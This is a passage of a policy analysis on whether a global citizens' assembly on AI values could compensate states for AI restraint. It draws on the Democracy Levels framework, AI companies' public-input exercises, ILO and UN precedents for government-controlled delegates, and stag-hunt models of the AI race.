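A government might benefit from the assembly without controlling anything, if the citizens happen to push AI models in a direction it likes. Suppose it gains $W$ when the models' values move its way and loses $W$ when they move the other way. Let $a$ be the chance that the assembly agrees with the government, and $p$ the chance that the assembly's decision actually changes the models. The expected value to the government is

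$$pW(2a - 1)$$

In the invented case, the restraint deal fell short by 2 billion dollars a year. If $W = 10$, $a = 0.8$ and $p = 0.1$, the assembly is worth 0.6 billion, less than a third of the shortfall. If developers had to obey the assembly, so that $p = 1$, it would be worth 6 billion, and the government would have good reason to want it.

Giving the assembly more power makes it more valuable only to governments that expect to agree with it. If $a = 0.5$, its value is zero however much power it has. If $a = 0.4$ and developers have to obey it, its value is −2, and the deal falls short by 4 instead of 2. A government that wants AI models to repeat its official history would probably prefer an assembly that developers could ignore.

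The value to the government depends on whether it agrees with a majority of the whole assembly, and its own six citizens have little effect on that. Suppose six people who each agree with the government 80% of the time replace six who vote at random, and everyone else votes at random. The chance of a result the government likes rises by about 4.5 percentage points. With $W = 10$ and $p = 0.1$, that is worth about 0.09, or $90 million a year. The other members will meet whether or not this government signs, so it gets most of the benefit of a friendly assembly anyway, and only its own citizens' contribution could depend on its signature.

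### How much power public input has had

The chance that citizens' decisions change the models depends on what developers have agreed to do with those decisions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Democracy Levels framework, a scale of how far an organisation that could decide alone, such as an AI company, has handed a particular kind of decision to a democratic process.

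| Level | What the democratic process does | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| L1 | Gives advice | Choose when to ask, set the question and interpret the answer |
| L2 | Writes a full decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it by a procedure or criteria it set beforehand |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Decline only what is infeasible or outside the agreed remit |
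| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a certain event occurs, such as the release of a new model | Object on the same grounds as at L3, but no longer choose when to ask |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Take part in a system of checks and balances |

The forty places in the invented case are at L1, because the body only advises. Experiments by AI companies have not gone much further. Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's 2023 exercise with a sample of Americans between L0 and L1. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. Without the participants doing anything differently, the exercise would have been at L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would accept or reject the results, and could have reached L3 if it had promised to adopt them.

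The social media company Meta has gone higher with its Oversight Board, which it did not design to represent the public. The board makes regular binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues put at L4, but its advice on broader policy is only at L1. Meta's Community Forums on AI, which are meant to be representative, are also at L1.

OpenAI ran a more international exercise in 2025. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

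The researchers then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion, because the model's earlier training included data on human preferences. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

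OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed amendments. In one approach a researcher wrote the proposals, and in the other an AI model did. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed some and rejected some. The researchers did not check the final proposals with the participants.

According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, OpenAI responded to the public input by clarifying that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Many participants also wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but the company refused because someone could use it to target individuals on a large scale. It postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for consenting adults.

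A finance ministry probably wouldn't pay much for these changes. Many governments would probably have sided with the company against the participants on tailored political content, since they worry about foreign propaganda aimed at their voters. If the participants' views had been binding, the exercise might have moved the models away from what those governments wanted.

The exercise fits the definition of L1, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that reach higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore has the least influence over the hard rules, where a say would be worth most. In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it updates the Spec, which lists public feedback as one of four regular sources of changes, alongside internal problems, new policies and new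 products.

Anthropic has since asked many more people a looser question. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Their answers may help Anthropic design its products, but they do not decide Claude's values. *Claude's Constitution* remains the final authority on those. People inside and outside the company contributed to that document, as did several Claude models, but contributing to it is not the same as having a vote on it.

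DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* reports similar criticisms by Claudia Chwalisz, who founded the organisation to promote citizens' assemblies. She says that the companies keep control of the agenda, that the results don't bind them, and that the processes can filter out people who know little about AI. Chwalisz also asks whether a process that a company commissions can oversee that company or mainly helps it look legitimate. She still regards the experiments as useful building blocks.

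A global assembly outside the companies might not have more power. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that no global public authority could enforce its recommendations. They point to an earlier global citizens' assembly on climate change, which produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements. They found it hard to identify any concrete effect beyond the participants' experience. They would rather fund local and regional assemblies, which are closer to authorities that can act.

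A restraint deal could supply some of the missing enforcement. The leading AI states could pass laws requiring their developers to adopt the assembly's decisions unless a regulator vetoed them for reasons set out in the treaty. That would bring the assembly to L2. Its decisions would matter much more, which would please some governments and alarm others, but no government would gain control over the votes.

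### Value without leverage

The claim that citizen participation has no value to a government also assumes that governments value only what they can trade, which is false as a general rule. A government cannot sell the extra safety it gets from signing or threaten to take it away, but safety may be its main reason to sign. Governments also spend heavily on clean water and vaccines without expecting to bargain with them.

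A government could value better AI models in its schools and hospitals in the same way, even though its citizens lack leverage. But these improvements would help compensate it for restraint only if they depended on its signature and were large enough to make up the shortfall. Improvements from a world lottery would not depend on the signature, and those from public input to model specifications have so far been far too small.

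Governments care about their standing too. They campaign for Security Council seats that carry almost no formal voting power, and the extra aid may not be their only reason. A state seat gives a government standing more naturally, since its own representative speaks for the country. But a government that helped to found a citizens' assembly, or hosted its meetings, might also gain some prestige. How much it would give up for that prestige depends partly on how its own voters, its partners abroad and the people of rival states respond to the assembly.

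## What happens when governments control the citizens who take part

A government could try to recover its leverage by controlling the citizens who take part. Suppose the foreign minister in the fishing deal identifies the forty lottery members and sends officials to their homes to tell them how to vote on the border. If all forty obey, the minister can again promise, withhold or trade their votes. But the forty are then effectively state delegates, and anyone who hoped to learn what ordinary people in that country think about AI values will learn only the ministry's views.

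Anyone who offers citizen participation as compensation faces a dilemma. Participation gives a government leverage only to the extent that it controls the citizens who take part, but that control takes away some or all of the citizens' own say.

An assembly that allots places by population gives the most populous countries the strongest reason to control their members. In the world assembly of 1,000 members, China, with about 1.4 billion people, would hold about 170 places. Those 170 members would decide practically every vote if they voted together and everyone else voted at random. They would still decide more than half of votes if each of the other 830 members had a 60% chance of voting "yes".

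Secret control of participants' votes is awkward to sell, because the government has to convince the buyer that it can deliver the votes while hiding this from the organisers. Two ministries could probably keep such a deal private for a while.

### Workers and employers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has faced this problem since 1919, when it began setting labour standards. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. All four vote individually. *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations* (Boockmann, 2000) explains that the government also appoints the employer and worker delegates, but needs the agreement of the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations. Unlike lottery members, these delegates have an organisation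 behind them, which may protect them from pressure.

When citizen delegates are free to choose, they often side with their counterparts abroad. In *Nongovernmental voters in international organizations*, Koenig-Archibugi examined 159 International Labour Organization (ILO) votes between 1966 and 2006. Workers' delegates from around the world were usually more united than the delegates of a single country, while employers were more often divided. Delegations from democracies were less united than others, even after allowing for other political and economic differences. A democratic government that promised its workers' vote to another state would have run a considerable risk of failing to deliver it.

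Boockmann's figures cover the final votes on ILO conventions from 1960 to 1997. Employers cast roughly 10% of their votes against, governments very few and workers almost none. No government, employer or worker delegate from an Eastern bloc country voted against a convention between 1960 and 1989. This suggests government control but is weak evidence of it, because about 90% of all votes in those decades were in favour, and the manager of a state factory may have had less reason than a private owner to oppose a rule on working hours.

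The ILO's members have argued about government-controlled delegates since the 1920s. According to Windmuller's *Soviet Employers in the ILO*, objectors challenged the workers' delegates from Fascist Italy at every conference from 1923 onward, and lost each time because employers and governments voted together to admit them. In 1936 the employers faced the same problem themselves when the Soviet Union sent Alfred Kaulin, who ran a department in the state's water transport commissariat, as its employers' delegate. The shipowners' group protested that if Kaulin was really a government official, such appointments would give "an undue preponderance of votes to certain Governments". A government that controls all four of its country's delegates has twice as many votes as one that controls only its own two.

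The ILO's secretariat replied that in a socialist economy the state was the employer, so a state official could properly speak for employers. The dispute returned when the Soviet Union rejoined in 1954. The conference voted to seat employers' delegates from seven communist countries on its committees, according to a newspaper report from that June in Papers Past, New Zealand's digitised newspaper archive. William McGrath, the chief American employers' delegate, threatened to recommend that the United States never send another employers' delegation.

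An independent inquiry the same year found that strictly requiring autonomy might exclude delegates from a large proportion of member states, including some that were not socialist. The conference generally continued to accept these delegates. *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization* (Beigbeder, 1979) concludes that genuine representation of all three groups was a fiction in most member states.

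In November 1975 the United States gave two years' notice that it would leave the International Labour Organization (ILO). The first of the four reasons in Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's letter was the "erosion of tripartite representation", meaning governments were coming to dominate the workers' and employers' groups. *The United States and the ILO*, a 1977 British official paper, treats this as a complaint mainly about developing countries, because communist governments had already controlled their delegates for decades. Beigbeder doubts that it was the decisive reason, since Washington had long put up with such delegates. The ILO's conference had also condemned Israel without an investigation and admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer, and the main American union federation was pressing hard for withdrawal.

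More recent evidence suggests that delegates and their organisations can lose independence without any change in the rules. In *Critical, co-opted, coerced*, Debre and Koliev studied the complaints that unions filed with the ILO against governments between 1994 and 2023. When an autocracy became more autocratic, the odds that its unions would complain about violations of the right to organise or bargain collectively fell by about 40%. When a democracy became less democratic, the odds of a complaint about any fundamental labour right rose by about 27%. International union federations did not make up for the missing complaints. Debre and Koliev cannot tell whether the quieter unions had been won over, had been threatened or were being careful.

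### Groups that governments organise themselves

At the United Nations, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) with consultative status can attend meetings, submit statements and speak, but they cannot vote. They are supposed to be free of government interference, but some are government-organised NGOs, which people in Geneva call GONGOs.

In April 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an analysis of the 106 organisations with this status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It found that 59 were closely connected to the Chinese government or the Communist Party. In 46 of them, people with government or party positions held senior posts, and ten received more than half their funding from the state.

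ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* counted an organisation as a GONGO if it got most of its funding from the Chinese government, had a current official in its leadership, or made pro-China statements at the UN. Of the 59 that qualified, 28 met at least two of these tests. The third test is the weakest, because people can praise their government sincerely. But only 3 to 13 organisations can have qualified on statements alone, because on ICIJ's counts the first two tests cover between 46 and 56, depending on how far they overlap.

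The organisations' charters support the finding. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), looked at 41 mainland groups that had sent in reports for a UN review of China's human rights record. It found 27 of their charters online, and 24 of those required loyalty to the Party. ICIJ also found 12 organisations that let the Party intervene in their decisions, which can include approving leaders or large donations. This is stronger evidence of control than a loyalty clause, which could be a formality.

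The Chinese embassy in Washington did not directly answer ICIJ's questions about these groups, but wrote that China had contributed "constructively to global human rights governance". The most active group, the China Society for Human Rights Studies, told ICIJ, "We are simply an academic institution." China's foreign ministry was more open in 2020, when it said it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to go global at the UN. The UN human rights office said it could not sort authentic NGOs from inauthentic ones, because the distinction would be unworkable and open to abuse.

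Beijing has gained a lot of speaking time by controlling these groups. Three Chinese NGOs were on the speakers' lists of the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, and 33 in 2024, when they appeared about 300 times. ICIJ found no criticism of China in their statements. At one 2024 session on China's record, government-organised Chinese NGOs took five of the ten NGO speaking slots. *China's efforts to block civil society access to the United Nations* (2025), by ISHR, a Geneva organisation that trains human rights activists, argues that such groups push out independent ones.

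But friendly speeches could not decide a vote. After the UN reported possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang in 2022, the council's member states voted on whether to debate the findings. President Xi telephoned several heads of state asking for support, and the proposal failed by two votes. Likewise, controlled members of a citizens' assembly that only advises would give their government favourable testimony, but probably little that it could sell.

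### How an organiser might detect control

A lottery makes it harder for a government to choose its spokespeople, but doesn't protect the people who are picked. The government can still control them in at least four ways, each of which may leave signs.

| Means of control | How it could work | What an organiser could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting candidates | The government supplies the names for the draw, or presses some of those drawn to decline | Members who differ from the census in region, religion or party membership; unusually many refusals |
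| Briefing | Officials coach members before the first session | Identical wording; opinions that stay fixed while other members' opinions move |
| Threatening families or careers | Police visit relatives, or an employer hints at dismissal | Sudden withdrawals; more agreement in open votes than in secret ones |
| Controlling what members read | The state blocks foreign websites or the assembly's own papers | Pages that do not load inside the country; members who cannot answer simple questions about the material |

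Selection is the part of the process that organisers can do most to protect from government control. They could pick random points on a map and recruit people who live nearby, so that no ministry supplies the list of names, but they would still need the government to let the recruiters in.

It is harder to tell whether a government has briefed the members, because people from the same country often share opinions and phrases without coaching. It is easier to check whether the government controls what they read, but moving the sessions abroad only partly removes that influence, because members will have spent their lives with the information their government allows. In China, rules on AI content also limit what chatbots may tell them at home.

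Threats are the hardest to see and probably the most effective. Activists told ICIJ that relatives in China had asked them to stop speaking out, and that they believed the authorities were behind the requests. In September 2013 the activist Cao Shunli tried to fly to Geneva for training in how to use the UN's human rights system. Chinese authorities detained her, and she died the following March after reportedly not receiving adequate medical care. China has said that nobody suffers reprisals for lawful activities. According to the UN human rights office, participation by Chinese human rights defenders had fallen to a record low a decade later. An organiser who counted only that year's threats would miss the people who had already decided not to take part.

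Comparing open and secret votes might expose some of this government control. If 162 of a country's 170 members vote the same way in public but only 102 do so in secret, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. For a country with six members, a drop from six to four would be very weak evidence. Control is therefore easiest to detect in the largest delegations, where it also does the most damage. But if the comparison were published, the government would learn that dozens of its citizens had disobeyed, and it might punish all of them.

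Organisers who find signs of control must then decide whether to exclude anyone. The UN office's worry about abuse applies here too, since a majority could use a rule for excluding controlled members to remove people whose opinions it dislikes.

### Permission to take part

A government can also gain leverage without influencing votes, by deciding whether its citizens may take part. It can keep recruiters out, block the assembly's website or stop members at the airport. Hardly anyone would notice if a country of 50 million left its six places empty. But if China refused, about a sixth of humanity would be missing, and the assembly could no longer plausibly claim to represent the world. The organisers, and any leading AI states that want their models' values to look widely accepted, might make large concessions to avoid that.

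Government control over who takes part is a serious objection to the claim that citizen participation gives a government no leverage. The objection is stronger if governments don't value that participation, because they then lose nothing by keeping their citizens at home, which makes the threat to do so easy to believe. Under the earlier bargaining formula, a country's share rises by half of what the organisers would lose without it. If they would lose 20 without China, China's share rises by 10. If they would lose 0.2 without a country of 50 million, that country's share rises by 0.1.

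The Soviet Union benefited from this kind of leverage in 1938 without making a threat. The ILO's employers wanted an international court to rule on whether a Soviet official could be an employers' delegate. A workers' representative from Czechoslovakia asked whether this was the moment for a step that might make the Soviet Union consider leaving, when several states had already left. The ILO's governing body voted 20 to 8 against going to court. In Windmuller's reading, governments did not want to antagonise a possible ally against Nazi Germany over a fairly minor matter, and the secretariat preferred a universal organisation to one with strictly independent delegates. The concession achieved little, as the Soviet Union sent no delegation that year and may have decided to stop taking part as early as the summer of 1937.

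The United States made its threat openly. According to a memorandum forwarded by Seidman (1975), *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for Economic Affairs (Seidman) to President Ford*, notice of withdrawal might make the ILO more willing to reform, but other members might think it was a bluff, and the United States might lose influence before it left. When the two years' notice ran out, the Pope and the governments of the Western democracies asked Washington to stay. It left anyway, and the ILO lost a quarter of its budget and abolished 110 posts.

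The American withdrawal had mixed results. According to Beigbeder, the ILO had not reformed its constitution by 1979, but its conference had failed to pass a new resolution condemning Israel, and the American departure seems to have influenced that vote. Carter (1980), in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, said that members had since taken steps to strengthen the independence of workers' and employers' delegates, though he had an obvious reason to present the withdrawal as a success. The ILO had also survived without its largest contributor, which probably made the next threat to withdraw less frightening.

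Much of the American leverage came from money, which a forgoing state would not necessarily contribute to a citizens' assembly. The United States paid about $20 million in 1977, while 56 countries paid the minimum of $15,915 each. In a world assembly, large and small countries would differ instead in how many members they had. With one place for every 8.2 million inhabitants, a country of 4 million would have no member in about 60% of draws, so its government would usually have nobody to withhold. Small states could refuse together, but the organisers could approach them one at a time, as richer states did at Doha. A government also gains no leverage by threatening to stay away if the other members would welcome its absence. South Africa, for example, left the ILO in 1966 when it was facing expulsion or suspension over apartheid.

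A government that controls its borders and its internet can keep its citizens from taking part much more easily than a democracy can, where citizens might accept an invitation against their government's wishes. Participants in a democracy can also decide for themselves to withdraw. The American unions and the US Chamber of Commerce had both decided to withdraw their delegations from the ILO before President Carter made the final decision.

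The organisers' rules can give smaller states this power too. At the ILO, if a government sends a workers' delegate but no employers' delegate, the workers' delegate may speak but not vote. A government of any size can therefore deny its workers a vote by sending no employers' delegate, while keeping its own two votes. At the UN, a committee of member states decides which NGOs receive consultative status, and any member can delay an application by asking trivial questions. An American diplomat told ICIJ that China and its allies take turns to block NGOs on one another's behalf. A small state with a seat on the committee can also trade favours in this way to keep NGOs from speaking.

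A large state could also ask for control as compensation, by letting its citizens attend only if it can vet them first. The organisers would then have members from every region but would know little about what many of them really thought.

Even if a government lets its citizens take part, their participation does not compensate it for AI restraint. A government that realises how much the leading AI states want its citizens to attend will treat their attendance as a favour and charge those states for it. In the invented case, the deal was already 2 billion dollars a year short, so a charge of half a billion a year would widen the gap to 2.5 billion.

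## Reply one: legitimacy and assurance

A government that gives up frontier AI has to keep its promise for years. It has to stop its own start-ups, turn away engineers who want public money and persuade each new parliament not to repeal the ban. All of this is easier if people accept that the body that makes the rules has the right to do so. An assembly of ordinary citizens might be more likely to win that acceptance than a committee of foreign diplomats, partly because no government instructs it.

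This kind of legitimacy would lower $C$, the government's cost of restraint, even though the government cannot trade legitimacy. The objection that a world lottery gives every country places whether or not it signs does not apply here, because only a government that signs has a ban to enforce. In the invented case, restraint costs 10 billion dollars a year. Suppose 2 billion of that goes on enforcing an unpopular ban. If the assembly cut enforcement costs by a quarter, the deal would be 1.5 billion short instead of 2 billion, and the gap would close entirely only if enforcement cost nothing.

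Restraint may not be very unpopular. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But an American who wants AI to slow down might still object to a treaty under which the United States stopped and China carried on, and the citizens of a forgoing state would have to accept a similar arrangement.

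### Evidence that a public voice makes institutions more acceptable

Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly selected groups different descriptions of an institution and compare their answers. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, asked about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the IMF, the UN Security Council and the UN climate convention. Both the institutions' procedures and their results affected people's opinions, as did whether these were democratic, expert or fair. The range of qualities that mattered was widest for the IMF, narrower for the Security Council and narrowest for the climate convention. A public voice is therefore one source of legitimacy among several, and a competent body of experts could draw on others.

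Climate negotiations offer a closer parallel, because governments there also ask people to bear costs for a benefit the whole world shares. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, ran three survey experiments on whether non-government groups should take part. People wanted environmental groups and scientific institutions involved, but not business. They also reacted more to changes than to existing practice. Excluding groups that had been taking part reduced the legitimacy of climate governance, and adding new ones increased it. Gampfer (2013), in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?*, concludes that governments could raise support for ambitious climate policies, where it is low, by involving civil society.

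A state that restrains AI would want much the same effect. But if people respond mainly to changes, an assembly may gain most of its legitimacy when it opens and little in the years afterwards, when the government still has to enforce a ban. The government might then have to keep supporting the assembly just to avoid the damage from closing it.

Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022) ran the survey closest to the question of a world assembly, published as *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*. In 2019 they asked 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States to choose between versions of the UN that differed in up to nine ways. From these choices they could estimate how much each feature added to a design's appeal. In their summary for general readers, Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United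 Nations*, they report that people preferred adding a second chamber to keeping the UN as it is. A chamber of directly elected representatives was more popular than one of national parliamentarians. In all six countries, the least popular idea was to make decisions binding only on states that accept them.

That last result should encourage anyone who wants states to accept binding limits on AI. However, people who pick a design on a screen give up nothing, and these respondents were choosing elected representatives, not citizens chosen by lottery. In a later experiment by Ghassim, with more than 42,000 people in 17 countries, support for a world government rose sharply when it was described as democratic, but also when it was described as focused on global problems such as climate change. A narrow remit might therefore win an AI body some of the same support without citizen participation.

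### When people dislike the outcome

People's views of a procedure depend partly on what it does for them. Ghassim and colleagues found that preferences varied with whether a respondent's own country would gain or lose influence. Chinese, Russian and American respondents tended to support their own governments' vetoes in the Security Council, while people in the other three countries disliked the present arrangement. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Martin Edwards's finding that people judge the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization mainly by their apparent effect on the national economy. A restraint deal does badly by that standard in a forgoing state, because closing a promising industry is a visible loss.

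Dellmuth and colleagues cite another finding, by Tana Johnson, that international bodies lose legitimacy when they give major states a special say. A deal that lets the leading AI states keep building while others stop has a similar flaw. An assembly in which a Kenyan and an American have equal votes might soften resentment of the deal, although people may notice that their countries still don't have equal rights to build AI.

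Real citizens' assemblies have had mixed results with difficult decisions. *Democracy without division* (Rentoul, 2026), a review of a book by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, says that they helped politicians in Ireland get past deadlock on same-sex marriage and abortion. In France, President Emmanuel Macron used an assembly to try to get round the yellow-vest protesters' opposition to green taxes on petrol, but failed.

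Irish voters later approved both changes in referendums, so most of them evidently liked the outcome. The French tax is more like a ban on frontier AI, because people at home bear the burden now while the benefit is spread across the world. Two cases are far too few to settle the matter, but the French one would discourage a cabinet that hoped an assembly would make an unpopular ban acceptable.

Governments' own behaviour gives the legitimacy reply more support. Between 1950 and 2011, countries were more likely to ratify environmental agreements that gave non-state groups better access to the parties' meetings, even after allowing for other differences between treaties and between countries, but legitimacy may not be the reason. In *Civil society in global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Betzold (2012) note that people usually expect such groups to supply governments with both information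 and legitimacy, and they doubt that the groups can supply either. Many of the groups have no democratic legitimacy, and agreements are often weak because governments lack political will, not information. An assembly chosen by lottery has a better claim to speak for the public than a pressure group, but it may do no more to create political will in a government that wants to keep its AI project.

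### Who receives the legitimacy

Dellmuth and colleagues measured what people thought of international bodies, not of their member governments. A state that forgoes building AI models gains from goodwill toward those bodies only if that goodwill makes the state's own ban easier to enforce. The leading AI states and their developers gain more directly, because they want people elsewhere to accept both their models and a rule that only a few may build them.

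Advocates of participation are fairly open about this. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* warns that without public engagement, both AI deployment and AI governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". Much of that backlash would fall on the companies that deploy AI. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 people who would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three AI constitutions. Some of the candidates would come from the leading AI companies, and the council would not draft any itself. The companies would thus get public approval for documents that some of them had written.

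In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore asks AI companies to consult hundreds of millions of people online about what AI should and should never do. National assemblies, and then a global one, could amend or replace the result. The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but which campaigners cite and states damage their reputations by violating.

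According to Landemore, states that refused to take part would risk their reputation and also exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential supplies of chips and computing power. A finance ministry would take that exclusion seriously because of the chips, which it already counts under $T$. If governments valued participation enough in itself, they would join without the threat of losing chips.

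Landemore also expects the document to give a coalition of states more leverage, because its members could coordinate around it. This is plausible, since twenty governments that all demand the same published rule are harder to buy off one at a time than twenty with different demands. But a government can cite the document whether or not it has given up frontier AI, so this leverage isn't a reward for restraint.

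*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* criticises company-run participation for leaving out the struggles over power and resources, including who gets the money, that make up much of real democracy. A forgoing state could similarly complain that its citizens help make the leading states' models acceptable while its treasury receives no payment for their help.

### The race as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first minister of digital affairs, make a different case. They argue that a world citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and governments, could help slow frontier AI. Its purpose would be to help rivals trust one another, not to reward anyone for stopping.

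They describe a race among American companies inside a race between the United States and China. The international race is the companies' best excuse, since they and American officials argue that binding rules would let China win. If the two governments ended their race, the companies could no longer make that argument.

Landemore and Tang think both races resemble a stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but each of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only for fear that someone else will.

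A table with invented payoffs shows how this would work between two leading AI states. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff, and the second is state B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A races** | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 10 by holding back and only 7 by racing. If A is sure that B will race, it gets 0 by holding back and 4 by racing. So each state does best by copying the other, and they can get stuck in a race that neither wants. Let $p$ be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. A holds back too if

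$$10p \geq 7p + 4(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p \geq \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

A races at 50% but holds back at 60%, even though it receives no compensation. If B reasons the same way, each state gets 10 instead of 4.

Landemore and Tang think this confidence requires verification and a witness all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators access like that of employees, and both have since named some. But Landemore and Tang point out that the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they use. Their reports may not reassure a rival company, and are even less likely to reassure a rival government.

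If they are right, independence is an asset. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to believe a delegate who takes orders from the other. A citizen who takes no instructions is useless as a bargaining chip, but might be a credible witness for the same reason. If a government secretly controlled its members, they would lose that credibility as soon as its rivals suspected it.

Assurance could also help to bring in a forgoing state, but by raising $S$, the safety it gains by signing, rather than $V$. In the invented case, $S = 3$. Suppose the cabinet got this figure by valuing signing at 6 if the leading states also hold back and at nothing if they don't, and by putting the chance that they hold back at 50%. If that chance rose to 83% in its view, $S$ would rise to about 5 and the deal would go through with $V$ still at zero.

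The government would then value the assembly for watching the leading states, and would have little reason to care whether its own country had four places or forty. The stag hunt also fits a mid-sized country less well, because other countries might restrain their AI development even if it did not, and it would still get most of the safety.

### If a state gains by racing anyway

The argument depends on the 7 in the table. Landemore and Tang believe a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. Suppose a state racing alone wins a prize worth 12, but has a chance $r$ of causing a catastrophe that leaves it with nothing. Racing alone is then worth $12(1-r)$ on average, which is 7 if $r$ is about 42%. If $r$ is below one in six, racing alone is worth more than the 10 from mutual restraint. A government that thinks a catastrophe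 is less likely than that will race even when it is certain its rival has stopped. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports. Taken literally, that describes a prisoner's dilemma with a huge prize. But politicians exaggerate, and a government that would welcome a mutual pause might talk this way to get better terms. Company leaders sounded more like players in a stag hunt. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace that month, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

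In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure exists in both games, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The games differ in what a state does once it is sure its rival has stopped, and neither Washington nor Beijing has been sure of that yet.

If the 7 becomes 12, even a perfect witness cannot stop the race. A state that knows its rival is holding back still gains 2 by racing, and the assembly has no money or chips to make up the difference. Suppose someone else pays each state 3 for holding back. Holding back is then worth 13 if the rival does the same and 3 if it races, compared with 12 and 4 for racing. This is a stag hunt again, in which each state holds back if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other will. A credible witness can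 help persuade each state of that. So a deal may need assurance once the payments are large enough, but assurance cannot replace them.

Fast detection can partly replace a payment. If B starts racing as soon as it discovers that A has cheated, A gets 12 only until then and 4 afterwards. If B takes a fraction $f$ of the deal's lifetime to find out, A's average payoff is $12f + 4(1-f)$. When $f$ is below three-quarters, this is less than the 10 A would get by keeping the deal. Good inspection might therefore deter cheating even in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma. It would not deter cheating if a short lead were enough to win for good, because B would respond too late.

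### What lay members could vouch for

Checking compliance with a restraint deal is largely technical work. It requires finding out how many chips a data centre is running, what a company is training on them and how capable the resulting model is. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but not to diagnosing technical incidents. Incidents need quick analysis, but assemblies meet over long periods, their members usually lack the specialised knowledge, and sharing the necessary information with them might create risks. Checking compliance raises the same problems, and rival governments are unlikely to let a thousand members of the public study their data centres.

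The members would therefore have to rely on inspectors. They could choose the inspectors, question them in public and announce the findings. How much assurance this would add depends on whether rivals doubt the inspectors' honesty or their ability.

Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is keeping the deal. Honest inspectors would catch 90% of violations and never raise a false alarm. But the government also thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody has corrupted the inspectors, who would then report that all is well whatever they found. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is complying is

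$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3)} \approx 0.73$$

If a trusted assembly chose the inspectors and the government's estimate of the chance of corruption fell from 30% to 5%, the same report would raise its confidence to 87%. That could change the decision of the forgoing state in the invented case, which needed about 83%. The two leading states in the stag hunt needed only 57%, so ordinary inspectors would have been enough for them.

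An assembly can do little to make up for poor inspection. If honest inspectors caught only 20% of violations, a clean report would raise the government's confidence to 54% without the assembly and 55% with it. Neither is enough for the leading states. In that case, funding better ways to detect secret training would do more for the deal than having a more trustworthy group announce the results.

It is also unclear whether governments would trust an assembly that much. Chinese officials might regard a body that Western academics helped to design as a Western one, while American officials would wonder what instructions Beijing had given the Chinese members. A panel of scientists from countries that both sides trust could also choose the inspectors, probably faster than an assembly would.

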